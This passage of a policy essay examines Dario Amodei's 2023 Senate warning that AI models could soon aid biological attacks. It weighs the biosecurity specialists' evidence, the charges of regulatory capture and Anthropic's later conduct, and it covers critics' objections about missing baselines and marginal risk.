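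The specialists themselves look more discriminating. Casagrande said that the same study would probably have found little risk a year earlier, and he reported a mixed result from the small planning experiment with RAND. Teams with a language model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but they did not plan the scientific side significantly better. A consultant who told clients what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to mention the second finding. However, the senators at the July hearing did not know any of this.

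### How much an expert's agreement adds

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much could depend on the specialists. It uses Bayes' rule, which describes how a person should change their mind on receiving evidence. In its simplest form, the rule works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

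Suppose a senator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, which gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An AI company then warns of the danger. Companies issue warnings for many reasons, so the senator thinks this one is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds rise to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

Independent biosecurity specialists then agree with the company. The senator thinks they would do so 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so their agreement is four times as likely if the danger is real. This raises the odds that it is real to 1.5, or a probability of 60%. The specialists' agreement raises the senator's estimate by 33 percentage points, compared with 7 for the company's word alone.

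But suppose the company decides which findings the senator hears about, and the specialists' agreement is now only 1.33 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds reach 0.5, a probability of 33%, barely higher than after the company's warning alone. This can happen even if every specialist reports honestly. Suppose they reach six separate conclusions, each with the 80% and 20% chances given above, and the company passes on only the most alarming. The chance that at least one of the six is alarming is almost 100% if there is a danger and 74% if there isn't, a ratio of about 1.36.

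| Starting belief | After the company's warning | After expert agreement (ratio of 4) | After selected expert agreement (ratio of 1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 60% | 33% |
| 5% | 7% | 24% | 10% |

A more sceptical senator, who starts at 5%, reaches only 24% even if the specialists are fully independent. A biological attack might kill so many people that a 24% probability could still justify legislation, but the senator could not say that the danger was likely.

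Anthropic's study probably belongs somewhere between the last two columns. The company commissioned the work, decided what to disclose and described it to the senators only in general terms, so it had the opportunity to select the evidence. But it presented the biology study as a trial of a method it hoped to use elsewhere, so it is unlikely to have had many reassuring studies on other subjects. Amodei also left out some alarming results along with some reassuring ones, which would be odd if he were choosing evidence for effect. A ratio of 2 would take the first senator's probability to 43%. The senators could not have estimated the ratio, because they did not know what else the specialists had found.

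### How Amodei later explained the finding

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some people had misunderstood the testimony or the work behind it. His clarification made the finding more believable in some ways but less striking in others.

He said the models usually could not yet supply the key missing pieces. Sometimes they could, but even then they sometimes made things up, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe". This is consistent with his Senate testimony, but makes it much clearer that the models usually failed.

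He also changed his account of what was missing. He had told the senators that it was not in textbooks, but he now said that some of it was scattered across many textbooks and the rest was tacit knowledge, such as what has gone wrong when a laboratory procedure fails. A patient person can collect the scattered knowledge without a model, so for that part a model would save time and effort, which is less uplift than providing knowledge the person could not otherwise get.

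Amodei told Patel that one could compare the newest models with earlier ones and see a trend pointing to "a real problem" in two or three years. He said this only a week after the hearing, so he very probably knew of such a comparison when he testified, although he did not say whether it was the large test that Casagrande later described. If he knew of one, the forecast rested on more than a general belief that bigger models do better. Amodei also agreed when Patel suggested that a model might go from being right one time in a hundred to one time in ten. He said he had seen many abilities emerge this way, including arithmetic in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

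Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He recalled that when Anthropic first raised biological risks in 2023, sceptics replied that all the necessary information was already on Google. He wrote that this had never been true, and that by the end of 2023 models were "clearly" giving information on some steps that Google could not. He cited no measurement from that year. In December 2023, Casagrande thought nobody could yet say whether a model was a better source than a search engine or a library. Amodei may have been relying on results that Anthropic never published, but on the public evidence he was more certain about 2023 in hindsight than his own consultant had been at the time.

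In the essay, Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to his position, which he says he has rarely heard. Models might be able to help with an attack without many people wanting to use them that way. The people who most need help are often disturbed and impatient, and a process lasting months may not appeal to them. He thinks this is flimsy protection, since a single determined group would be enough, but he also thinks attacks probably won't follow as soon as they become possible. This limits what the 2023 specialists could have contributed, because they could judge what a model knew about biology, but how many people are willing to act on it is a question about crime and terrorism.

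### Whether the warning cost Amodei anything

People generally find a statement more credible when it harms the person making it, because that person has no obvious reason to lie. Amodei's defenders can make this argument about his testimony. Goldman supports the general principle with some evidence from a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, but a gap that size suggests that a sponsor's interests affect what gets published. An unfavourable result from a company's own study therefore deserves attention.

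Amodei said that products like Anthropic's showed the first signs of a grave danger, that the danger could arrive within two to three years, and that strict safety tests might slow AI development substantially. All three statements look unfavourable to Anthropic. How much credit he deserves for them depends on how much each one harmed his interests when he made it.

Reporters noticed the contrast between the product and the warning. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with the fact that the warning came from an executive whose company describes its products as tools "that people can rely on". But Amodei spoke about "today's AI tools" in general, so any damage fell on his competitors too, and he soon added that Anthropic had put protections in place. A customer could have come away thinking that AI was dangerous and that Anthropic was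 the careful supplier. For those who think the warning served the company, the main question is whether it was good for business.

He made a more damaging admission to Patel. Asked about thieves backed by a foreign government, Amodei said that if stealing Anthropic's models were a state's top priority, "they would succeed". This was a specific admission about his own company, and a competitor could have quoted it to a customer. It also bears directly on biology, since a thief could run a stolen model without Anthropic's monitoring. Of Amodei's statements that summer, this one best fits the idea of an admission against interest, although he did not make it to the Senate.

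Amodei's forecast is harder for the public to check than its date suggests. Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, and he explains how a novice can check one. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anybody in the right place can see whether the prediction was right. Someone who repeatedly makes correct predictions of this kind must know something. Amodei, however, predicted what models would be able to do if nobody restrained them, and finding that out takes more specialists and more tests, many of them run by AI companies. The absence of an attack would not refute him.

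He also told Patel that the danger was not certain and that "it could be 50-50". Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 5%. The danger arriving on time would be ten times as likely on Amodei's forecast as on the sceptic's, while its failure to do so would be only 1.9 times as likely on the sceptic's as on Amodei's. Amodei therefore stood to gain much more credit from being right than he would lose from being wrong. The same is true of anyone who gives even odds on something that others think improbable, and he was right to admit his uncertainty, but it means he risked less by naming a date than it seemed at the hearing.

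Amodei did know that a failed warning could hurt. Patel reminded him that he had co-written OpenAI's announcement that it would hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and that the fear now looked laughable. Amodei answered that the announcement had been tentative and had called the decision an experiment. He also said that people judge the organisation as well as the text, and ask whether it "produces a lot of hype" or has credibility. But senators still took him seriously in 2023, so the early false alarm cannot have hurt him very much.

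That leaves the slowdown, which could have hurt Anthropic the most. Amodei accepted that possibility in his prepared statement but left it out of his opening remarks. In the statement, he immediately added that the standards would ideally encourage companies to race to be the first able to deploy advanced systems safely. The tests he wanted would have applied to his competitors too, so Anthropic would not have fallen behind by obeying them, and they would have slowed the company only if Congress passed a law. He was also testifying, in July 2023, before a chairman who already wanted regulation.

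In 2023 Amodei told Hawley that restraints needed to be in place by 2025 or 2026. In the January 2026 essay, he argued instead that governments should begin by requiring companies to be open about their safety practices and wait for clearer evidence before imposing more. He made a partial exception for biological weapons, for which he thought the time for targeted legislation "may be approaching soon".

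Amodei wrote that since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a classifier that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. It accounts for close to 5% of the running costs of some models, which reduces the company's profit margins. No law required this, and he worried that other companies could save money by removing similar protections. The expense came two years after the hearing, so it does not show that Anthropic sacrificed anything by testifying. But it is better evidence that Amodei believed the specialists than anything he gave up by quoting them to the Senate.

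## The case that the warning served the company

A week before the hearing, Meta released the second version of LLaMA, which was free for most businesses to download and use. Anthropic was selling access to Claude 2. Its chief executive then told senators that AI models might soon help people carry out biological attacks, that developers should have to pass tests before releasing new models, and that freely downloadable models were becoming dangerous. He relied on specialists his company had engaged and on results the public could not examine. If Congress had done everything he asked, Anthropic might have faced fewer competitors and gained a reputation for building powerful AI and handling it carefully.

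This is the strongest version of the suspicion, and it could be true even if Amodei didn't lie. People who run a company can believe in a danger and still favour the remedies that suit them. The suspicion also combines four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most familiar claim is that Amodei wanted rules only large companies could afford. A safety test costs about as much for a small developer as for a large one. If compulsory tests cost $5 million per model, they would add 5% to the costs of a developer that spends $100 million on training and 250% to those of a start-up that spends $2 million. A law can avoid this by exempting small developers, so it matters whether Anthropic supported such exemptions.

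Rules can also hurt a rival of any size that gives its models away. Anthropic could easily comply with a law that required developers to monitor users and withdraw dangerous models, but Meta could not do so for a model that people had already downloaded.

The warning might have helped Anthropic even if Congress did nothing. An investor may take a warning that a model could soon help someone make a weapon as evidence that the model is very good at science. Amodei said that current models gave incomplete and unreliable help, so the warning would have promoted Anthropic's next model more than the one it was selling. This claim is hard to test because a sincere warning would have the same effect.

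The remaining claim is that the specialists supported the company that paid them. Consultants usually know what a client hopes to hear. A manufacturer that sends a toy to a laboratory, for example, wants a report saying the toy is safe. It was less clear what Anthropic hoped to hear from Gryphon. A finding of danger would give Anthropic something to tell Congress, but it would also mean extra work on safeguards before a launch. If Anthropic did want an alarming result, though, nobody involved had a financial reason to resist one, since Gryphon stood to get more work from it.

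### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have a well-known model of how moral and commercial motives combine. Bruce Yandle named it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, do so because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, and he had been surprised to find that industries sometimes feared losing the costly rules he wanted to abolish.

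Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that a lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. He also wrote that you can recognise bootleggers by their interest in the details of a rule. They want to "limit competition, not intake", so they would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays.

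One of his examples is Weyerhaeuser, an American timber company that restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. Restrictions for the same purpose put more than five million acres of federal timberland off limits to loggers. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. Its profit has no bearing on whether the owl needed protecting. Likewise, evidence that Anthropic stood to gain from a warning would not show that the warning was false.

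Yandle's signs that bootleggers are at work include rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a result, and stricter requirements for newcomers than for existing producers. Amodei's proposals show little of either. He wanted new models to pass tests, which is closer to requiring a result. His rules would have exempted Claude 2, which was already on sale, but developers replace their models so often that this advantage would not have lasted long.

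Two details in the prepared statement look worse. Amodei proposed compulsory tests for "all models" and did not mention an exemption for small developers. He also wrote that trained models were vulnerable to "export" through theft or "uncontrolled release", and a company that publishes its model's parameters might object to being grouped with thieves. But these were a few lines in a six-page statement, and a company's response to actual bills is much better evidence of which details it prefers.

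The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI before the hearing. In a June essay that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted, he called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and complained that the bootleggers win. He repeated the comparison on a podcast his firm sponsored, as Fortune (2023) reported two weeks before Amodei testified. Andreessen also described fear of new technology as a "moral panic", but that claim is not part of Yandle's model, and the Baptists in it can be right.

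At the hearing, Bengio and Russell were harder on open-weight models than Amodei was. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Bengio said an immediate remedy would be to stop releasing more large pretrained models, and that governments could bring this about. Russell thought open-source developers might have to accept liability for misuse, and compared them to a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. The two professors fit the role of Baptists in Yandle's model, which predicts that respectable outsiders will argue for the rules a company wants. But one would expect the same if the danger were real, so their support does not settle the matter.

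### Google's stake and the fear of captive agencies

Hawley began by asking who owned Anthropic. Amodei confirmed that Google was an investor and guessed that its stake was in the "low double digits", with no control of any board seats. Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10% of the company, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. Those figures imply that Anthropic was then worth at most about $3 billion.

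Amodei said the relationship was mainly about hardware. Anthropic needed chips to train its models, and the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing. Hawley asked why the deal had not been public when it happened, and Amodei replied that he could not speak for Google. He also said nobody was integrating Claude into Google Search, but he would not rule it out. Google had invested in late 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley presses Anthropic CEO over Google stake and influence*, and Anthropic had named Google its "preferred cloud provider" the following February.

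Anthropic was small beside Google and Microsoft, but the stake meant it could afford compliance costs that would have stopped a start-up without such a backer. This weakens one defence of Amodei, that heavy regulation would have hurt Anthropic most because it was small.

Hawley, however, feared that Google would use a model like Claude to hold people's attention and sell them things. When Amodei explained that Anthropic trained Claude not to produce misinformation, Hawley asked, "do you tell it not to help massive companies make a profit?" His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described these questions as being about the role of Big Tech in smaller AI firms. Hawley never suggested that Amodei had exaggerated the biological danger for Google's benefit.

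Blumenthal himself raised the risk of regulatory capture, saying that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate and that "this one is too important to allow it to become captive". He proposed letting private citizens sue AI companies so that enforcement would not depend entirely on an agency. He asked the witnesses to endorse the idea and noted "nodding heads", though the record does not show whose. Such lawsuits could have cost Anthropic a great deal of money, but a nod would not have committed the company to supporting them.

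He had good reason to worry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture more likely, including rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and an industry that knows much more than its regulators. The biology study is a clear example of the last condition, since Anthropic had the results, the model and a contract with the people who had tested it, while senators had only a summary.

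Some writers use "capture" more loosely. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) treats it as possible capture when the big AI developers, including Anthropic, have a large say in policy. By that definition, a company that discovers a danger and persuades Congress to act on it is guilty of capture even if the resulting law is excellent and costs the company money. The accusation is more useful when it means that a company got rules that benefit it at the public's expense.

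In his prepared statement, Amodei took up the related question of why anyone who feared AI would build it. His answers concerned AI's benefits, America's adversaries and the need for powerful AI to make AI safe. He did not address regulatory capture in them, and all three are also reasons for Anthropic to continue its business. The biology study gives the third some support, because the specialists needed a model without its public safeguards, which only a developer could provide. But a developer could have provided that access without asking for any particular law.

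### What Amodei said about open-weight models

Amodei did not bring up open-weight models in his opening remarks. Blumenthal asked about them near the end of the hearing, after suggesting that business decisions might have driven Meta's release of LLaMA. Bengio answered first. Amodei then said he strongly shared Bengio's view but wanted to be precise about his own, which he qualified at length.

- In most scientific fields, open source is a good thing because it speeds up progress.
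- Within AI there was room for small and medium-sized open models. He did not think anyone considered them seriously dangerous, and their benefits might outweigh their costs.
- Even the largest open models released so far carried relatively limited risks. "Construed very narrowly, I'm not sure I have an objection," he said.
- There might be ways to release a model openly so that its safeguards were harder to remove. He called this a much harder problem and wanted the advocates of open release to solve it.
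- The term "open source" was misleading here. It usually refers to small developers who improve their work quickly, which he approved of, whereas he was worried about large companies releasing models that had cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

He objected to the direction open models were taking, and used the biological forecast to explain why. If frontier models were two to three years from posing biological risks, he argued, then continuing to release ever larger open models was "a very dangerous path". He was therefore using Anthropic's study, which had tested only the company's own kind of model, in an argument about its competitors' products.

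The step is reasonable, since an open model as capable as a closed one would be at least as dangerous. But it assumes that open models would catch up with closed ones, and Amodei didn't estimate how long that would take. If they trailed by two years, the danger from open models would arrive in four to five years instead of two to three.

He exempted small models and small developers, so his warning is hard to explain as a plan to crush small rivals. The exemptions fit better with a wish to restrain Meta. But Blumenthal had just criticised Meta's release of LLaMA, and anyone who sincerely feared open release of the largest models would also have worried about Meta first.

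### The critics and their interests

Accusations of self-interest intensified that autumn. In September, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley told an audience that established AI companies were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". He was talking about Altman and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023).

In a post on X on 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. His account is very close to Yandle's model, with Bengio and Hinton as the Baptists. LeCun feared that if regulation destroyed open-source AI, a few companies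 from the American West Coast and China would control "people's entire digital diet".

LeCun did not mention biology in the post. Futurism mentioned a pandemic when describing his argument, but in its own words. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported that he also blamed calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among leading companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely. This explanation is perhaps more plausible than greed, since people who think they are unusually responsible can ask for self-serving rules with a clear conscience.

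Casado told the December forum that calls for restraint and licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of start-ups. He named no company and did not discuss biology. Unlike Blumenthal and Bengio, Amodei had not asked for licences, but he had asked for a compulsory test before release, which has much the same effect.

Casado also defended open source as a safety measure, arguing that thousands of people can inspect published code and repair its flaws. This works for security holes in ordinary software but less well if the flaw is dangerous knowledge in a model, because the people who find it cannot remove it from copies that others have already downloaded. He claimed that the industry had "now solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, when researchers were nowhere near solving it. He gave no data for this claim, though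 he had complained that alarmists lacked data.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the most careful version of the argument in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). He wrote that large companies, including some that would rather not compete with open-source software, had an interest in "hyping up fear" to obtain licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He saw similar incentives for non-profit organisations, which could raise money to fight dangers they had invented, and for individuals, who could earn speaking fees. He conceded that some people who spread such fears were sincere.

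In a separate passage, Ng argued from conversations with biologists that making a biological weapon would remain difficult even with AI's help. He accused nobody of inventing that danger and wanted government agencies to study it. His charge of hype was about AI alarm in general, not Anthropic's study.

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of increasingly powerful AI systems. David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups.

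Amodei replied in a statement a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He added that the California law Anthropic had just supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard.

| Critic | Target | Did he address biology? | Commercial interest |
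|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, October 2023 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Not in the post | Worked for Meta, which released open-weight models |
| Casado, December 2023 | Unnamed large companies | No | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups |
| Ng, December 2023 | Unnamed large companies, non-profits and individuals | Yes, separately and without alleging bad faith | Runs AI Fund, which builds start-ups |
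| Sacks, October 2025 | Anthropic | Not in the post | Co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures |

All four critics had a financial interest in the side they were defending or worked for it, so anyone who dismisses Amodei because of his interests must dismiss them too. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) fairly described technology leaders as calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that would favour them, and reported that they did not all want the same rules. The critics' arguments still need answers, but none of the four offered evidence that the biosecurity specialists had reached the wrong conclusion or that Anthropic had influenced it.

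### What Anthropic did afterwards

Amodei's reply to Sacks appealed to the company's record, which is better evidence of its motive than what either man said. But an action is useful evidence only if a sincere company and a self-interested one would probably have acted differently. This is hard to judge because a self-interested company might want heavy regulation to burden its rivals, though one trying to protect its own profits usually wants light regulation.

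The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic declined to support the original version and asked legislators to drop a proposed state regulator and limit the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

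A company trying to burden its rivals would probably not have asked for a weaker bill. But the request is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony. He had told Blumenthal that ideally tests would catch dangers in advance, so that "there's basically prior restraint", because "we never want the bad things to happen in the first place". A year later, his company asked California to rely more on penalties after the fact. Anthropic argued that the science was too young for detailed rules, and Amodei had told senators that testing was in its infancy. Still, the request looks more like an attempt to limit Anthropic's own obligations than an attempt to capture a regulator.

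In June 2025, Amodei wrote in the New York Times against a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. He wanted a national law requiring companies to be open about their testing. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A company that cared only about its own costs would have welcomed the ban, because it would have prevented fifty states from regulating it. Opposing the ban also risked annoying an administration that awarded government contracts. His opposition is fairly good evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted as little regulation as possible, but a company hoping to burden its rivals would have opposed the ban too.

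That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law that Amodei later cited against Sacks. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Its revenue threshold is the best answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted rules only big companies could afford, because it exempts smaller companies from the main requirements. However, supporting the law took no great sacrifice, since Anthropic already published such a policy and the law made its large competitors do the same. Anthropic could have endorsed it out of either sincere concern or self-interest.

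Spending on biological safeguards is most closely connected to the 2023 warning. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 security and deployment protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy to a new model before establishing that the model needed them. The company has since paid for the expensive classifier that Amodei described in his January 2026 essay. A company that had invented the danger to impress Congress would have had little reason to keep paying for safeguards that no law required.

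Self-interest could explain some of the spending. An attack with Claude's help would be a disaster for Anthropic as well as the victims, and few customers ask the questions that the classifier blocks. OpenAI introduced comparable biological precautions that July, so Anthropic's precautions don't prove that it was unusually virtuous. But it makes sense for a company to protect itself against a disaster only if its leaders think the disaster could happen, so the spending is good evidence that they believed the warning, whatever else they hoped to gain from it.

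Political donations are weaker evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. An opposing group, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Yandle's bootleggers also pay to get the rules they want, so the donation fits his model. It fits sincerity equally well, since a company that believed in a danger and expected wealthy opponents to block any law would probably spend money too. The size of the opposing fund suggests that many people in the industry expected the rules to hurt them.

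The same month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, removing its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A self-interested company would do this once keeping the promise threatened to hurt its business.

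Amodei could answer, as he had in his prepared statement, that stopping alone would only help America's adversaries. But that argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and Kaplan presented the policy to the Senate forum as a sign of how seriously the company took catastrophic risk. Senators who gave Anthropic credit for the pledge were relying on a promise that lasted less than two and a half years. Abandoning it supports the company's critics more than anything else Anthropic has done since the hearing.

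In September 2026, Amodei returned to the subject of slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two proposals depended on competitors and governments. Anthropic had also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

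The evaluators and the summer pause burdened Anthropic somewhat even if its rivals did nothing, so they are better evidence of sincerity than the call for a general slowdown. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to protect whoever is ahead, and Anthropic was among the leaders by 2026 but not in July 2023. That autumn, Fortune described OpenAI as widely seen to be far ahead of its rivals, so when Amodei first told the Senate that a substantial slowdown might be necessary, he was proposing something that could have kept his company in second place or worse.

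## The case that the evidence was too thin and too secret

A critic can believe that Amodei was sincere and his specialists competent, and still think his Senate testimony went beyond what they had found. Alexander Titus came close to this position at the forum of 6 December 2023. He had been the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology, and was by then leading a research group at the University of Southern California that designs tests of what AI can do in the life sciences.

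Titus (2023) wrote in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD* that he had talked to many people red-teaming models for biological misuse. Every assessment he had seen suggested that the models could pull together information useful to someone planning harm, and he didn't dispute this. But each time, he asked the testers how much of the information was already on the internet and how much the model added to the existing risk. As far as he knew, nobody had made that comparison.

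### The missing comparison

Titus was slightly out of date, because Casagrande told the same forum about the small planning experiment with RAND. But Casagrande agreed with Titus that a large comparison was needed, and called the lack of one "a major shortcoming of our work so far". He wanted one partly because it would show which kinds of help matter most to an attacker, and therefore which ones developers should block first. Anthropic had also asked in July for a comparison with a search engine, and wanted to repeat it with each new generation of models.

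Suppose red teaming finds that a beginner can complete 60% of some task with a model's help. The model adds very little if the beginner could have completed 55% with a search engine, but a great deal if the beginner could have completed only 10%. Red teaming produces the same 60% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the model adds without that comparison.

Titus's two questions to the testers are not quite the same, though. A model could help a great deal even if all the information in its answers were already on the internet, because it can find the right information and answer follow-up questions. People use chatbots to write software for this reason, although the internet is full of free programming lessons. Searching Google for each of the model's answers therefore would not show how much the model helps. Testing that requires giving one group of people a model and another group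 only the internet, then comparing how well they do.

Such an experiment needs more people than one might expect. Statisticians usually want a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a proportion *a* of people succeed without the model and a proportion *b* succeed with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

7.8 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*b* − *a*)²

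A study would need about 29 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 40%, about 200 to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, and about 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The last case is a problem because very few beginners would succeed at something this difficult, and a model that doubled their number could matter a lot. Researchers can use fewer people if they score written plans on a scale, but then someone has to judge how much a better plan raises the odds of a real attack.

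The RAND experiment had only a few teams, so finding no significant difference on the scientific side of the plans was not evidence that none existed. Casagrande suggested that the models of 2023 might have made too many errors, or that the participants might have been too unfamiliar with them to use them well. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that the danger would grow. But a sceptic could fairly ask what result would have reassured him, since he had an explanation for the reassuring half of this one.

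Titus worried that lawmakers could underestimate the danger and let the technology advance without anyone measuring the risk, or overestimate it and hold back new medicines and better crops, so that people would die or go hungry. He wanted economists, doctors, drug developers and ethicists to join the discussion, which AI developers and biosecurity specialists had so far dominated. His objection has some force against Amodei's proposals, which would have applied to powerful models in general, including those that medical researchers use. It has less force against Amodei's request for money to improve the science of testing, which would have paid for the baselines Titus wanted.

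### Ng's bottleneck argument

The week after the forum, Andrew Ng raised a related doubt in a letter to readers, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). He wrote that a biological attack would involve planning, experiments, manufacturing and the attack itself. He had seen no evidence that AI would make the whole process much more efficient, rather than help a little with some steps.

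He relied on Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much faster a job will run if they speed up one part of it. If a tool helps with a share *p* of the work and makes that share *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*]

Ng imagined a step that takes 10% of the effort. Even if AI made that step instantaneous, the other 90% would remain, so a 100-day project would still take 90 days. He chose the 10% as an example and had not measured anything.

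The law works well for people who can already do every step and want to finish sooner, such as a team of trained scientists, but badly for the people Amodei was worried about, who cannot do some of the steps at all. Someone stuck on a step will never finish, however short it would be for an expert, so a tool that gets them past it does more than save a tenth of their time.

In his statement to the Senate forum, Ng proposed a better way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, which is to list the steps that lead to it, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. He used this method to estimate the chance that a rogue AI would drive humanity extinct, and got one in ten million over a century. He did not apply it to biological weapons, but asked government agencies to do so.

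Suppose a project has ten steps, and a person has a 90% chance of completing each of the first nine but only a 1% chance of completing the tenth. The chance of completing all ten is 0.4%. If a model raises the chance on the tenth step to 50%, the overall chance rises to 19%, about fifty times as high. But suppose two of the ten steps have a 1% chance and the model can help with only one of them. The overall chance still rises fiftyfold, but from 0.004% to 0.2%, so the person will still almost certainly fail.

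Ng's argument still holds in this second case. If a would-be attacker faces several obstacles and the model removes only those caused by missing information, the rest still protect everyone else. Amodei forecast that models would supply "all the missing pieces", but he meant pieces of knowledge. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge, which Anthropic's study wasn't designed to measure.

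Ng and Amodei disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Ng suspected that if AI made an attack dramatically easier, it would do so by revealing specialised procedures that were not public. Amodei had told the Senate in July that models were beginning to do this. Ng said he had seen no evidence of a large effect, and Anthropic had published none that he could have examined. If models did turn out to be revealing such procedures, Ng thought there would be a case for removing that knowledge from their training data.

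His Senate statement also proposed an early warning sign. Before a poorly equipped terrorist could use AI to design dangerous organisms, he argued, rich pharmaceutical companies would be using it to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply. This is a reasonable test for the invention of new organisms, but a poor test of whether a model can guide a beginner through work that specialists already know how to do, which was Amodei's subject. New drugs also need years of trials and regulatory approval, a delay that an attacker would not face.

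### Extra risk and the six steps for measuring it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed the baseline objection into a framework for open-weight foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The framework measures marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what people already faced. Marginal risk is broader than uplift. A model could make an individual more capable but add little risk to society if existing defences would stop that person anyway.

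Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was too weak to establish how much open models add to the risk of biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, beyond the risk from older technology. They also found that earlier studies had contradicted each other partly because they examined different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the framework's six steps. Anthropic's model was closed, but the steps apply to it almost as well as to an open one.

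| Step | What Amodei, Anthropic and Casagrande had made public by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | The specialists wrote detailed threat models, and Anthropic kept them private |
| Analyse the existing risk without the model | Amodei said some of the knowledge was missing from Google and textbooks; nobody gave a measurement |
| Analyse existing defences | Amodei said scarce knowledge was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe" and did not discuss the others |
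| Give evidence of the added risk | Anthropic's opinion that the effect was probably small but growing, and a preliminary experiment with RAND |
| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Anthropic said new training and filters helped, without figures, and warned that they could not protect open-weight models |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Several, spread over three documents |

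Anthropic had covered the first step thoroughly in private and said something about all the others, but its evidence was weakest on the fourth, which matters most. That is a serious gap in a finding a company presents to lawmakers.

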